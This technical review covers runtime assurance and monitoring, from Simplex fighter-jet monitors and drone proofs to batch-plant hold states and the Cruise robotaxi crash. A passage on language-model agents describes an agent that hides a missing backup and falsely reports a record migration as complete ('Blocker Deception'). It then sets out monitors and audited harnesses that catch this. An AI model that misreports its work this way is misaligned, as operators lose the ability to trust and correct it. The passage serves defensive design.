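These totals also omit the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. They don't show how often it pulled up unnecessarily either. Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor, found a similar gap when he reviewed the programme in 2003. The accident study he received lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates, so he obtained them himself. He then found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow reactions or incapacitated pilots, which helped him make the case for installing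 the system.

### Which parts need the most trust

Hook and Skoog trace an industry standard for runtime assurance back to this work on fighters and its later extension to small drones. ASTM International, a standards body, published the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It is intended for uncrewed aircraft, though parts of it may suit crewed ones.

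The standard uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, such as a neural network or a part originally made for cars. The trusted components around it must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment sets. The standard also allows a person to serve as the complex function, as on the F-16, or as the backup.

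Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give NASA's preliminary recommendations to inform regulators and standards bodies. They recommend a level of assurance that matches the severity of the worst outcome the design is meant to prevent and is never lower than that of the component the design watches. The table summarises their recommendations for each trusted part, along with the ASTM requirements they cite.

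| Trusted part | Its job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input checking | Give the monitor and backup valid data | It rejects invalid values and sends the right data to each function |
| Monitor | Detect approaching danger in time | Its conditions come from the hazard analysis, each piece of its code traces back to a requirement, and it works in all foreseeable conditions |
| Switch | Connect one controller at a time | There is always exactly one source of commands, and switching does not make the system unstable |
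| Backup | Keep the system safe | It is available on demand and safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it |

The last entry repeats the Simplex condition. A test that starts the backup only from calm, level flight does not meet it, because the monitor is more likely to switch to the backup when the aircraft is fast, tilted or close to something. Brat and Pai also want developers to verify that the monitor and backup will operate in the conditions assumed for them.

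Anything that disables the watched component must not also disable the monitor or the backup. In NASA flight tests with small drones, the runtime assurance ran independently of the unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). But separate software is not enough if both programs use the same faulty GPS receiver. Similarly, no check based on Starliner's own clock could have revealed that the clock was wrong.

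Brat and Pai suggest that designers may tolerate more false alarms when the monitor guards against a more serious outcome. This works for a drone that can pause in a hover, but an unnecessary 5-G climb by an F-16 in close formation could cause the kind of accident the system exists to prevent.

NASA and ASTM differ on how much assurance the monitored complex function still needs. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to conventional assurance of that function. NASA's Brat and Pai keep the normal assurance obligations, partly as a second layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. They add that ASTM itself warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

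Arithmetic supports NASA's position. If an autopilot needs rescuing once every 100 flight hours and one rescue in 1,000 fails, the aircraft has a failed rescue about once every 100,000 hours. If the autopilot needed rescuing only once every 10,000 hours, the same monitor and backup would fail about once every 10 million hours. Full conventional assurance may be impossible for a neural network, but testing it until it rarely needs rescuing still makes the aircraft safer.

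### What the proofs cover

Slagel and colleagues at NASA have proved when a Simplex system stays safe, using PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Let $S$ mean that the system is safe, $M$ that the monitor's test passes, and $G$ that the system is in a state the backup can handle. The monitor checks $M$ at intervals no longer than $\tau$. The system always satisfies $S$ if three things are true:

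1. At the start, $S$ is true and so is either $M$ or $G$.
2. From any safe state, the advanced controller keeps $S$ true until the monitor's next check, and if $M$ has become false by then, $G$ is true.
3. From any state in $G$, the backup keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

One example is a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. Suppose it can speed up or brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the closest it may get to the wall is a point 100 m from its start. $G$ then means that the vehicle has covered at most 50 m and is moving at no more than 20 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 50 m, so the backup can always stop the vehicle in time.

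The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except its acceleration limit, so engineers could replace the controller with a newly trained neural network without repeating the proof, as long as the limit still holds. Slagel and colleagues also learned from working through the proof how often the monitor has to check.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), the same team applied the method to three drone operations. In one, two drones fly towards each other at up to $V$, and the backup makes one of them move sideways with acceleration $A$. To keep them at least $D$ apart, it must start when the distance between them is

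$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

The square root is the time needed to move $D$ sideways, and $2V$ is the highest speed at which the drones can approach each other. With $V = 20$ m/s, $A = 4$ m/s², $D = 20$ m and a check every half second, the distance is about 167 m. The proof assumes that the other drone keeps flying straight, so the guarantee no longer applies if it dodges to the same side.

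In another operation, the drone has wings and cannot hover, so the backup turns it and flies it back towards the centre of its permitted area. In the model, the buffer around the normal flying area must be as wide as two turning radii plus the distance the drone can fly between checks. At 25 m/s, with a turning radius of 50 m and a check every half second, the buffer must be 112.5 m wide. The equations do not include wind. A full circle at this speed takes about 13 seconds, during which a wind of 5 m/s would push the drone about 63 m sideways, more than half the width of the buffer.

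The proofs also assume that the monitor receives the true position and speed at each check. Engineers have to add sensor error to the model or widen the margin, and show by testing that the real aircraft brakes, turns and responds at least as well as the modelled one.

LeanSafeHRC (Rashid, 2026) is a monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, which allows proofs about the same program that runs. This removes the risk that a programmer makes a mistake when turning a verified design into code.

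The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, and whether a person or an emergency signal is present. It classifies the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency and responds by letting the robot continue, slowing it, or ordering a protective or emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor always chooses a response the safety policy permits for that level of risk, lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the level is safe, and never chooses a harsher response than the policy requires.

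These theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, including bad ones. If an engineer set the stopping distance to 1 cm, the monitor could let the arm keep moving 2 cm from a worker's hand without violating any theorem. If a camera missed the worker and reported an empty workspace, the monitor would classify the situation as safe as long as the other readings were normal. The monitor checks each reading separately, so it does not account for how quickly someone is approaching, and the proofs do not cover how long the robot takes to stop. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations and has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors.

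Each project covers some of what the other leaves out. NASA's proofs include motion and the delay between checks, but they are about a mathematical model, so someone still has to show that the flight software matches it. Rashid's proofs apply directly to the program but don't include motion. In both cases, even if the proof is correct, the machine can still hit someone if its brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed.

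### When the monitor is as hard to build as the system

Runtime assurance helps only if the monitor and backup are easier to verify than the component being monitored. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises the possibility that they are not. If a monitor needs a second neural network to recognise danger, engineers have to justify trusting that network too.

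Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, tried to avoid this on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images and guided the steering. Three simpler methods estimated how far the aircraft had strayed from the line: one used GPS, another conventional image processing and the third motion sensors. The system relied on whichever had the highest confidence and could command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

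The team deliberately produced bad steering by training the network only on morning images and running it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration worked because checking whether an aircraft is still near the centreline is easier than steering it well from camera images, and because the check can use GPS instead of a camera.

The three methods, which used images, GPS and motion sensors, were not fully independent. The image-based estimate could reset the GPS position, and either of these could supply the starting value for the motion sensors. If the image processing mistook another painted line for the centreline, the error could spread to all three. The design therefore needs to check each value before one method passes it to another.

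Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors, each for one danger, to a single monitor for all of them. Engineers can verify a ground-collision monitor and a boundary monitor separately, and a fault in one need not disable the other. However, the two monitors may trigger different manoeuvres at the same moment, for instance when a drone near the edge of its permitted area is also heading for a hill. Hook and Skoog's design gives priority to the danger with the worst consequence. Safety then also depends on that priority rule, so engineers have to verify it for every combination of alarms.

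A monitor can also be simpler if it checks for a more cautious condition. Recognising a pedestrian in the rain may be as hard for a car's monitor as for the car's main software. Radar can detect any solid object ahead without recognising it, but the car will then sometimes brake for harmless rubbish, with some risk from the traffic behind. This works where unnecessary stops are safe and cause little disruption. Otherwise, the monitor needs better recognition, which may be as difficult to achieve as it is in the main software.

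Software agents raise the same problem. A database tool can check the server's identifier before each deletion with only a few lines of code, and its backup is to not run the command if the identifier is wrong. No check that simple can tell whether an email to a customer is misleading, because that requires understanding the email and the facts behind it. A second language model might catch many misleading emails, but it could share the agent's misunderstandings, and nobody can verify it as thoroughly as the database check.

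Refusing a command works as a backup only if the system can safely stay in its current state. An agent that loses access halfway through moving a set of records may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither, so the safe state depends on which step the agent has reached. An agent can also obey every limit on its individual commands and still move the wrong customers' records.

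## Checking that the procedure is still on course

A drone inspecting a dam can stay inside its boundary, avoid every obstacle and land gently, yet still fail to photograph the cracked section. It might have skipped that section after losing a command, or taken the photograph while the wind was tilting the camera towards the sky. A drone can also fly so far along the dam that it no longer has enough battery to return. A monitor that checks only for collisions and boundary crossings would miss all of these problems, at least until the battery ran out. To catch them, a monitor has to track which steps are complete, what the plan assumed and what the rest of the run will need.

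### Rules about order and time

Engineers can write rules about a whole run in temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, give examples for small drones. One is about order: the flight software must log each message to the actuators before removing it from a queue. For a single message, a simplified version of the rule is

$$\neg\,\text{removed}\;\; U \;\;\text{logged},$$

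where $\neg$ means "not" and $U$ means "until". Another rule sets a deadline: after a take-off command, the drone must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds. In symbols,

$$\Box\bigl(\text{take-off command} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,40]}\,(\text{altitude} \ge 600)\bigr).$$

The box means "at every moment of the run", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond means "at some point in the next 40 seconds".

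A model checker tests such a rule against every run that a model allows. A runtime monitor tests it against one real run as events arrive, so the answer often depends on events that haven't happened yet. The table tracks both rules through an invented take-off.

| Time | What happens | Log before removing | 600 ft within 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone receives the command and a message joins the queue | Not yet known | Not yet known |
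| 12 s | The software logs the message at 170 ft | True | Not yet known |
| 15 s | The software removes the message | True | Not yet known |
| 31 s | The drone reaches 430 ft | True | Not yet known |
| 40 s | The drone reaches 555 ft | True | False |

If the software had removed the message at 8 seconds, the order rule would have become false immediately. If the drone had reached 600 feet at 35 seconds, the deadline rule would have become true then, with five seconds left. A rule that something must always hold, such as a minimum battery voltage, can become false at any moment but becomes true only when the run ends.

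A monitor can report "not yet known" when a problem is already visible in the data. At 31 seconds, the drone has averaged about 830 feet a minute and would need more than 1,100 to meet the deadline. If the system waits for a definite verdict, it loses nine seconds in which it could have responded.

### What R2U2 adds

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitoring system that began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. It runs two observers for each rule about the future. One gives a final true or false as soon as the data allow. The other gives true, false or "maybe" at every time step, so a control program always has a current answer. A gap in these answers means that the monitor has stopped.

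R2U2 can also combine verdicts to find the cause of a problem. NASA once grounded a drone called Swift for 48 hours while engineers investigated a fault disrupting its data transmissions. A configuration mismatch had corrupted a growing number of data packets from the magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. Rozier and Schumann report that R2U2, when later used to analyze the recorded flight, could diagnose the fault in real time. It used six rules, including a limit of one bad packet every 30 seconds, and fed their verdicts into a Bayesian network that estimated the probability of each possible fault. In one test, the evidence fitted a broken sensor and a flight-computer fault equally well, and the network could distinguish them only if engineers specified that the sensor was more likely to fail.

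R2U2 can read a system's data without changing the software that produces them, which matters on an aircraft that is already certified. However, it still needs computing power. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* reports that a first attempt to install it on a NASA robot failed for lack of resources, and that a redesigned version then distinguished between faults in real time.

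A rule in temporal logic can be precise and still be wrong. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu use R2U2 to watch a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft in simulation. If a serious violation occurs, their design can switch to a backup. One rule should raise an alarm when the heading is off by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds:

$$\Box\bigl((|h| > 10^\circ)\; U_{[0,9]}\; (|h| \le 8^\circ)\bigr).$$

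Under the usual meaning of "until", this formula also fails as soon as the error is 9 degrees, because 9 is neither above 10 nor at most 8. A formula that matches the description better would require any error above 10 degrees to fall to 8 or less within nine seconds.

The drone rules also conflict. One limits the climb to 150 feet a minute, but another requires the drone to reach 600 feet in 40 seconds, which takes an average of 900 feet a minute. Rozier and Schumann meant these rules as illustrations, but a drone subject to both would break at least one on every take-off. A solver could find the conflict before the first flight if engineers also gave it the relation between climb rate and altitude.

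### When the plan rests on a false assumption

A planner's proof that its plan will achieve a goal depends on assumptions, and wind can violate one of them during a flight. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues call it a silent mission failure when the goal is then not met but the user may believe it was.

One example is a search-and-rescue drone. Its planner divides the search area into zones and assumes that one picture covers a whole zone. This is true only if the drone is level and near its target point when it takes the picture. A low-cost camera may need several seconds to take a high-resolution image, so a monitor checks the drone's position, height and tilt from the capture command until the camera responds. The drone may roll or pitch by no more than about 3 degrees during that time. Without this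 check, the plan would mark the zone as searched even if the picture missed a person there.

The monitor also records how far the drone strays into any no-fly zone. Gorostiaga and colleagues tested this check on data from real flights, after the drone had landed. Memory use stayed at about 13.4 megabytes throughout, which matters because a monitor that stored every event could run out of memory before a long procedure ended.

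A second monitor predicts the route of a winged drone on patrol by simulating it with the current wind and the drone's own guidance rules. The monitor can trigger three responses. If the drone is going to pass far from the centre of a target zone, it tries again. If it is going to miss the zone completely, it skips that zone and flies to the next one. If it is drifting too far from its path, it abandons the mission and lands.

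Gorostiaga and colleagues tested this monitor only in simulation, with steadily increasing wind. On the second trip to one location, the monitor predicted a miss of more than 100 metres, and the system recalculated the path until it found one that would reach the target. Later the wind became too strong, and the drone received a command to return to its launch point. The predictions depend on how well the simplified flight model matches the aircraft. The drone must also tell its operator about any location it skips, because an unreported skip would be another silent failure.

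### Paying for the next leg and the way home

Suppose that a drone has 600 watt-hours (Wh) left in its battery. The next leg of its inspection will use 250 Wh, the return from the end of that leg will use 280 Wh, and the operator wants 100 Wh in reserve at landing. A check on the leg alone would allow it, because the drone would still have 350 Wh at the end. The correct check is

$$B \ge E_{\text{leg}} + E_{\text{return}} + R,$$

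where $B$ is the energy in the battery, $E_{\text{leg}}$ and $E_{\text{return}}$ are the energy needed for the leg and the return, and $R$ is the reserve. The right-hand side is 630 Wh, so the monitor refuses the leg.

In the expected conditions, the drone could fly the leg and still get home with 70 Wh. But if a headwind increased the energy needed for the return by a quarter, the drone would use all 350 Wh and have none left for a second landing attempt. A low-battery alarm set at 100 Wh would not help, because it would sound on the way home, when the drone could no longer avoid the shortage.

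The monitor could offer a shorter leg instead. If returning from the drone's present position would cost 130 Wh, and this cost rises evenly to 280 Wh along the leg, the drone can fly a fraction $x$ of the leg as long as

$$600 - 250x \ge 130 + 150x + 100.$$

This gives $x \le 0.925$, so the drone can inspect about 92% of the section before it has to turn back. The estimates should allow for bad conditions, and the monitor should repeat the calculation during the leg, using the drone's actual energy use so far.

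The same check works for time. Suppose a software agent has three hours before staff return to work. Moving the next batch of records takes an hour and a half, undoing the move would take an hour and a quarter, and the operator wants half an hour to spare. That adds up to three and a quarter hours, so the agent should not start the batch.

### Skipped checkpoints in simulated driving

A self-driving car can fail its mission without crashing if its high-level planner gives faulty commands. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car a mission with required checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a limited fuel budget. They then injected faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, approach or enter restricted regions, or waste so much fuel that the car could no longer finish.

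Their monitor checks each command before the car carries it out:

1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and mission progress one step ahead.
3. It checks that the car would be safe from collision and inside the road, and that it could still complete the mission.
4. It repeats the prediction for a set number of steps. If any step fails the check, it rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

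Tsai and Hariri compared six set-ups in 108 runs each, using the same traffic, routes and faults.

| Set-up | Missions completed | Detection rate for infeasible missions | Restricted-region violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Platform-safety monitor with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% |
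| Simplex with a platform-safety monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The margins of error are about 9 percentage points or less, so the rise from 44% to 73% is unlikely to be due to chance. The zeros confirm a blind spot in the platform-safety methods, but they follow from the design, because these methods had no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or the budget.

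The mission monitor without prediction detected many of the problems and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run on average, but the car completed no more missions than with no monitor. It often detected problems too late for the car to recover. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, the car completed 52% of missions. This rose to 72% with four steps, but only to 73% with six or eight.

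The 59% detection rate appears to be a share of all runs. The car completed 44% of those even without a monitor, so many of the faults did not ruin the mission. The rate therefore does not mean that the monitor missed 41% of the missions that would have failed.

The fallback was a clearer weakness. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs that used their monitor, and the fallback had activated in all of them. Dense traffic was a factor in 21, and 24 involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. Slowing down and staying in lane cannot take a car back to a checkpoint it has passed, and may not be the safest response in heavy traffic. The car also needed a way to plan a new route.

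The study shows that the method can work in a simplified highway simulator, where the monitor has the exact mission rules and the experimenters place the faults near important decisions. A real car would have to deal with wrong maps, unreliable sensors and faults that nobody anticipated. It is unclear how often the monitor would interfere with a planner that is working correctly. In runs without injected faults, it wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, but the averages could all have come from only six runs per setting.

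### Audited progress for language-model agents

If a language-model agent wrongly writes "backup complete" in its notes, it may treat this as fact for the rest of the run. Longer memory does not correct the mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature that lets the company's coding agent keep notes when its context window, the text it can process at once, fills up. These notes preserve details that a summary might lose, but they can also preserve false information.

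Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, separate the record from the work. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and manages its context. Theirs divides a task into rounds, with three roles:

- A manager keeps the list of requirements, files and facts, and chooses the next subtask. It cannot see or change the computer, so it relies on the audit reports.
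- An executor starts with a fresh context, carries out the subtask and reports what it did.
- An auditor inspects the result with tools that should not change it, and compares what it finds with the subtask's requirements.

The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it. Other items stay pending, blocked or untrusted. The harness also checks for file changes during the audit. If the auditor alters a file, the manager cannot use its report to mark an item as completed.

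In one test, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the errors before and after the repair. It had to take pictures of the original errors first, because it couldn't do so once it had changed the file. An ordinary agent edited the spreadsheet too early and scored 0.45 out of 1. The new harness kept the missing pictures on a list of pending requirements, so the next executor took them before making the repair, and the score rose to 0.87.

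In another test, an agent had to apply heading styles through a word processor's menus. The ordinary agent edited the file directly and stopped when the headings looked right, so it scored zero. With the harness, the executor used the menus, and the auditor checked the style of all 15 headings in the file itself.

The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Test | Model | Comparison system | LongHorizon-Harness |
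|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix graphical programs and a command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The last row corresponds to 7 and 12 tasks out of 34. The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit a total of 35.

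WeaveBench is the cleaner comparison because both systems used the same model and the same software to carry out the work. On OSWorld, the comparison agents worked through single actions on the screen, while the new harness could also use a command line, which may explain part of the gain. In all of these tests, the harness changed several things at once, including the division into subtasks, the fresh contexts and the audits, so the totals do not show how much the audits contributed.

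The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The auditor accounted for between 19% and 38% of the harness's tokens. A stronger model may need fewer repeated rounds. On 17 game tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher and used about a third fewer tokens with the harness.

These are completion scores, so they do not directly measure safety. In the main tests, the same model filled all three roles, so the auditor could misread a requirement in the same way as the executor. The audit comes after the subtask, when a heading can still be corrected but an email can't be recalled. A subtask that contains a commit point therefore needs a separate check before the executor acts.

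### Why "done" is not evidence

An agent can encounter an obstacle, such as a missing file, and omit it from its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a safety document for two of its models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

Suppose an agent must move 12,000 customer records and compare each one with a backup. The backup file is missing, so the agent moves the records without comparing them and reports that the move is complete. An operator or a second agent reading only this report cannot tell that the agent skipped the comparison.

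The file system, however, returned an error when the agent tried to open the backup. A monitor can read that error from the tool's own log and apply a temporal rule:

$$\Box\bigl(\text{tool call fails} \rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{same call succeeds} \,\lor\, \text{operator receives the error})\bigr),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". If neither has happened when the agent tries to finish, the monitor sends the error to the operator and keeps the task open. The agent then has no opportunity to leave the obstacle out.

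This rule catches only failed calls that appear in the log. If the agent never tries to open the backup, the log will contain no error from that step. The completion check therefore also needs positive evidence, such as a comparison record for each of the 12,000 customers. The check should compare each record's customer number and contents, using a program that the agent cannot edit. Counting the records in the new database would not be enough, because 11,900 correct records and 100 duplicates also add up to 12,000.

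Independent evidence also has to affect what happens next. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often had evidence against a false belief but carried on. If a monitor only adds a warning to the agent's text, the agent could ignore that too, so the software should keep the task open until someone resolves the warning.

### What developers monitor

Developers of autonomous systems have tended to use simpler checks. In a survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), 34 people answered a question about how they monitored their systems. Checks on the values and ranges of variables made up 29% of the answers, monitoring of requirements 21%, and checks that actions had achieved their intended postconditions 16%. People could choose several methods, and the percentages appear to be shares of all the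 answers, so the proportion of developers who checked postconditions may be higher than 16%.

The study appeared in 2025, but respondents answered its survey from April to June 2019. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, and many of the respondents worked on spacecraft, aircraft or military systems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how companies monitor language-model agents today.

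In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 91 people who work with machine learning reported trouble with declining model performance, slow responses, limited resources and security violations. Monitoring also added work, because they had to learn, connect, configure and maintain the tools. Among other improvements, they wanted software that could generate and install monitors automatically. That would save effort, but someone would still have to check the generated rules for mistakes like the one in the taxiing formula.

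Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also asked what happened when a component broke a rule or made an error. Notifying a human operator made up 30% of the answers, and handing control to one made up 20%. Only 14% were about the system adapting its own mission.

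## Stopping, undoing and handing over to people

Notifying an operator, the most common response in that survey, helps only if the system stays safe until the operator acts. Whether it can stay safe that long depends on the step it has reached. The right response to the same fault may be to wait at one step, go back at another and carry on at a third.

### One fault, several responses

Suppose a plant makes resin in a stirred vessel. The controller purges the vessel with nitrogen, loads the raw material, warms it and adds a catalyst to start a reaction. The reaction gives off heat, so a pump has to circulate cooling water until the reaction ends. Adding the catalyst is the commit point, because nobody can take it out again.

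The table gives illustrative responses for when the main cooling pump fails and a weaker backup pump starts.

| Step when the pump fails | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purge the vessel | Continue to the end of the purge | Purging needs no cooling |
| Load the raw material | Finish loading, then hold | A closed vessel is easier to leave than a half-full pipe |
| Warm the material | Retreat: turn off the heat and cool the material | Warm material could slowly start to react |
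| Wait to add the catalyst | Hold, and hand the decision to an operator | Cool material can wait for hours |
| **Commit point: add the catalyst** | | |
| React | Continue stirring and cooling, and inject an inhibitor if the temperature reaches its limit | The mixture produces heat whatever the controller does |
| Empty the vessel | Stop and close the outlet | Finished, cooled resin can stay where it is |

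During the reaction, an emergency stop that simply cuts the power would be the worst choice, because the stirrer and the backup pump would stop while the mixture kept heating up.

Each response is a small procedure with its own preconditions. For example, the inhibitor works only if the stirrer can mix it in, so a power cut that stops the stirrer needs a different response. The controller may also be unable to determine whether it has passed the commit point, for instance if the catalyst valve stops reporting its position. It should then treat the catalyst as already in the vessel. If that is wrong, the plant loses some time, but wrongly treating the vessel as free of catalyst could let the reaction run out of control.

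### Holding, stopping and resuming

ISA's *Batch Control* (2010), an edition of the ISA-88 standard for batch plants, includes a model of the states a procedure can be in. Four commands matter most when something goes wrong.

| Command | What the controller does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Brings the equipment to a condition in which it can wait | Restart, stop or abort |
| Restart | Carries out the actions needed to resume | Normal running |
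| Stop | Ends the run in a controlled way | A reset, then a new run |
| Abort | Ends the run quickly, without waiting for the usual shutdown steps | A reset, then a new run |

Rockwell Automation's *Hold a batch*, a help page for batch-control software, lists the same three ways out of a hold. The model separates "holding" from "held" because the equipment needs to go through steps, such as closing a feed valve and waiting for the pressure to settle, before it reaches a condition it can stay in. An operator who sees "holding" on the screen knows that the equipment is not yet at rest. Engineers must write the actions for holding, stopping and aborting at each step. In the resin plant, aborting during the reaction would inject the inhibitor.

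"Restarting" is a separate state for a similar reason. Suppose that the plant holds the procedure just after three purge cycles have brought the oxygen down to 0.8%, below the limit of 1%. During a three-hour hold, a small leak replaces 2% of the gas in the vessel with air. The oxygen level is then

$$0.98 \times 0.8\% + 0.02 \times 21\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

The log still correctly records a completed purge, but loading flammable material is no longer safe. Before it resumes, the controller has to measure the oxygen again and recheck every other precondition that could have changed. A software agent that waits overnight for someone's approval has the same problem, because a colleague may have edited the records or updated the database in the meantime.

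The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines similar states for packaging machines and also distinguishes suspending from holding. A machine suspends when the cause of the stop is outside it, such as a blockage further down the line, and typically resumes without an operator once the blockage clears. It holds when the cause is inside, such as a shortage of material, and can resume when the cause has cleared or when an operator gives the command. The operator could restart the machine before the cause has cleared, unless the software checks the conditions as the machine returns to normal running. The OPC Foundation's version allows a machine to return to holding while it is preparing to resume, so a failed check leads back to a hold. The 2015 industry specification does not allow this.

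### The Cruise accident

A fallback that works as designed can still cause harm if the system chooses it based on a mistaken account of what has happened. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath.

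Cruise (2024) released the investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below count from when the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again, to pull over |
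| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The software detects that one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

After a collision, Cruise's software made the taxi either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on the type of collision. The software worked out the point of impact from the positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, so the taxi was set to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

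A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to pull over, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the taxi's position as a place to stop.

Exponent's analysis for Cruise found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the parts worked as specified, but the result was still dangerous. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The taxi stopped because of the difference in wheel rotation; otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

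Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the Cruise taxi should not have moved until the position of every pedestrian was clear, including any who might be underneath. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car left in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Koopman notes that Cruise had been publicly criticized for taxis that blocked streets, and suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead designers. It means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but moving to reach that stop may not be the least dangerous thing to do.

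Viewed as a written procedure, the pull-over lacked a precondition. The software should have required positive evidence that nobody was under or against the taxi before moving it. Losing track of a pedestrian just before a collision doesn't provide that evidence, so the software should have treated the pedestrian's location as unknown and kept the brakes on.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, says that a software update would have kept the taxi stationary in this accident. That claim covers one type of collision, with a pedestrian low on the ground in the taxi's path. It is weaker than a rule against moving after any collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is trapped. The update also has no record in driverless service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise had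 ceased operating by then.

### Whether a person has time to take over

Cruise had staff who could help its taxis remotely. According to Koopman, they connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over after stopping for only about a twentieth of a second. If it had waited, the staff would have had minutes to respond. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the staff to keep the taxi where it was.

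Handing control to a person is a valid fallback only if

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{safe}},$$

where the terms on the left are the times the person needs to notice the alert, understand the situation and act, and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is how long the system can remain safe without help.

Suppose a ship is sailing itself through a narrow channel when its steering becomes unreliable. A remote operator needs 40 seconds to understand the situation, but the ship will reach shallow water in 25. Handover would come too late, so the ship needs an automatic fallback, such as stopping its engines and dropping anchor. It can still alert the operator, as long as its safety doesn't depend on the operator responding.

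The designers could also try to gain time. If the ship could halve its speed at once, the operator would have 50 seconds. That is enough for the 40 seconds needed to understand the situation, but if the operator also needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and 10 to act, the total is 55 and the ship still runs aground. If a monitor could instead predict the problem 35 seconds earlier, the operator would have 60 seconds, with 5 to spare. This margin is like a drone's switching distance, except that the backup here is the operator, who is slower.

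The time a person needs to take over varies widely. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported an experiment in which 26 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway took back control when asked, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been reading a magazine. A handover designed for the average driver would fail for the slowest ones. These times cover only taking control, which a driver can do before understanding what is wrong.

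Reaction times for ordinary driving are shorter and can mislead. Research that Exponent cites puts them at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an attentive driver who expects a hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. Those drivers were already driving and watching the road, whereas a remote operator who oversees several machines may first have to find out which one needs help.

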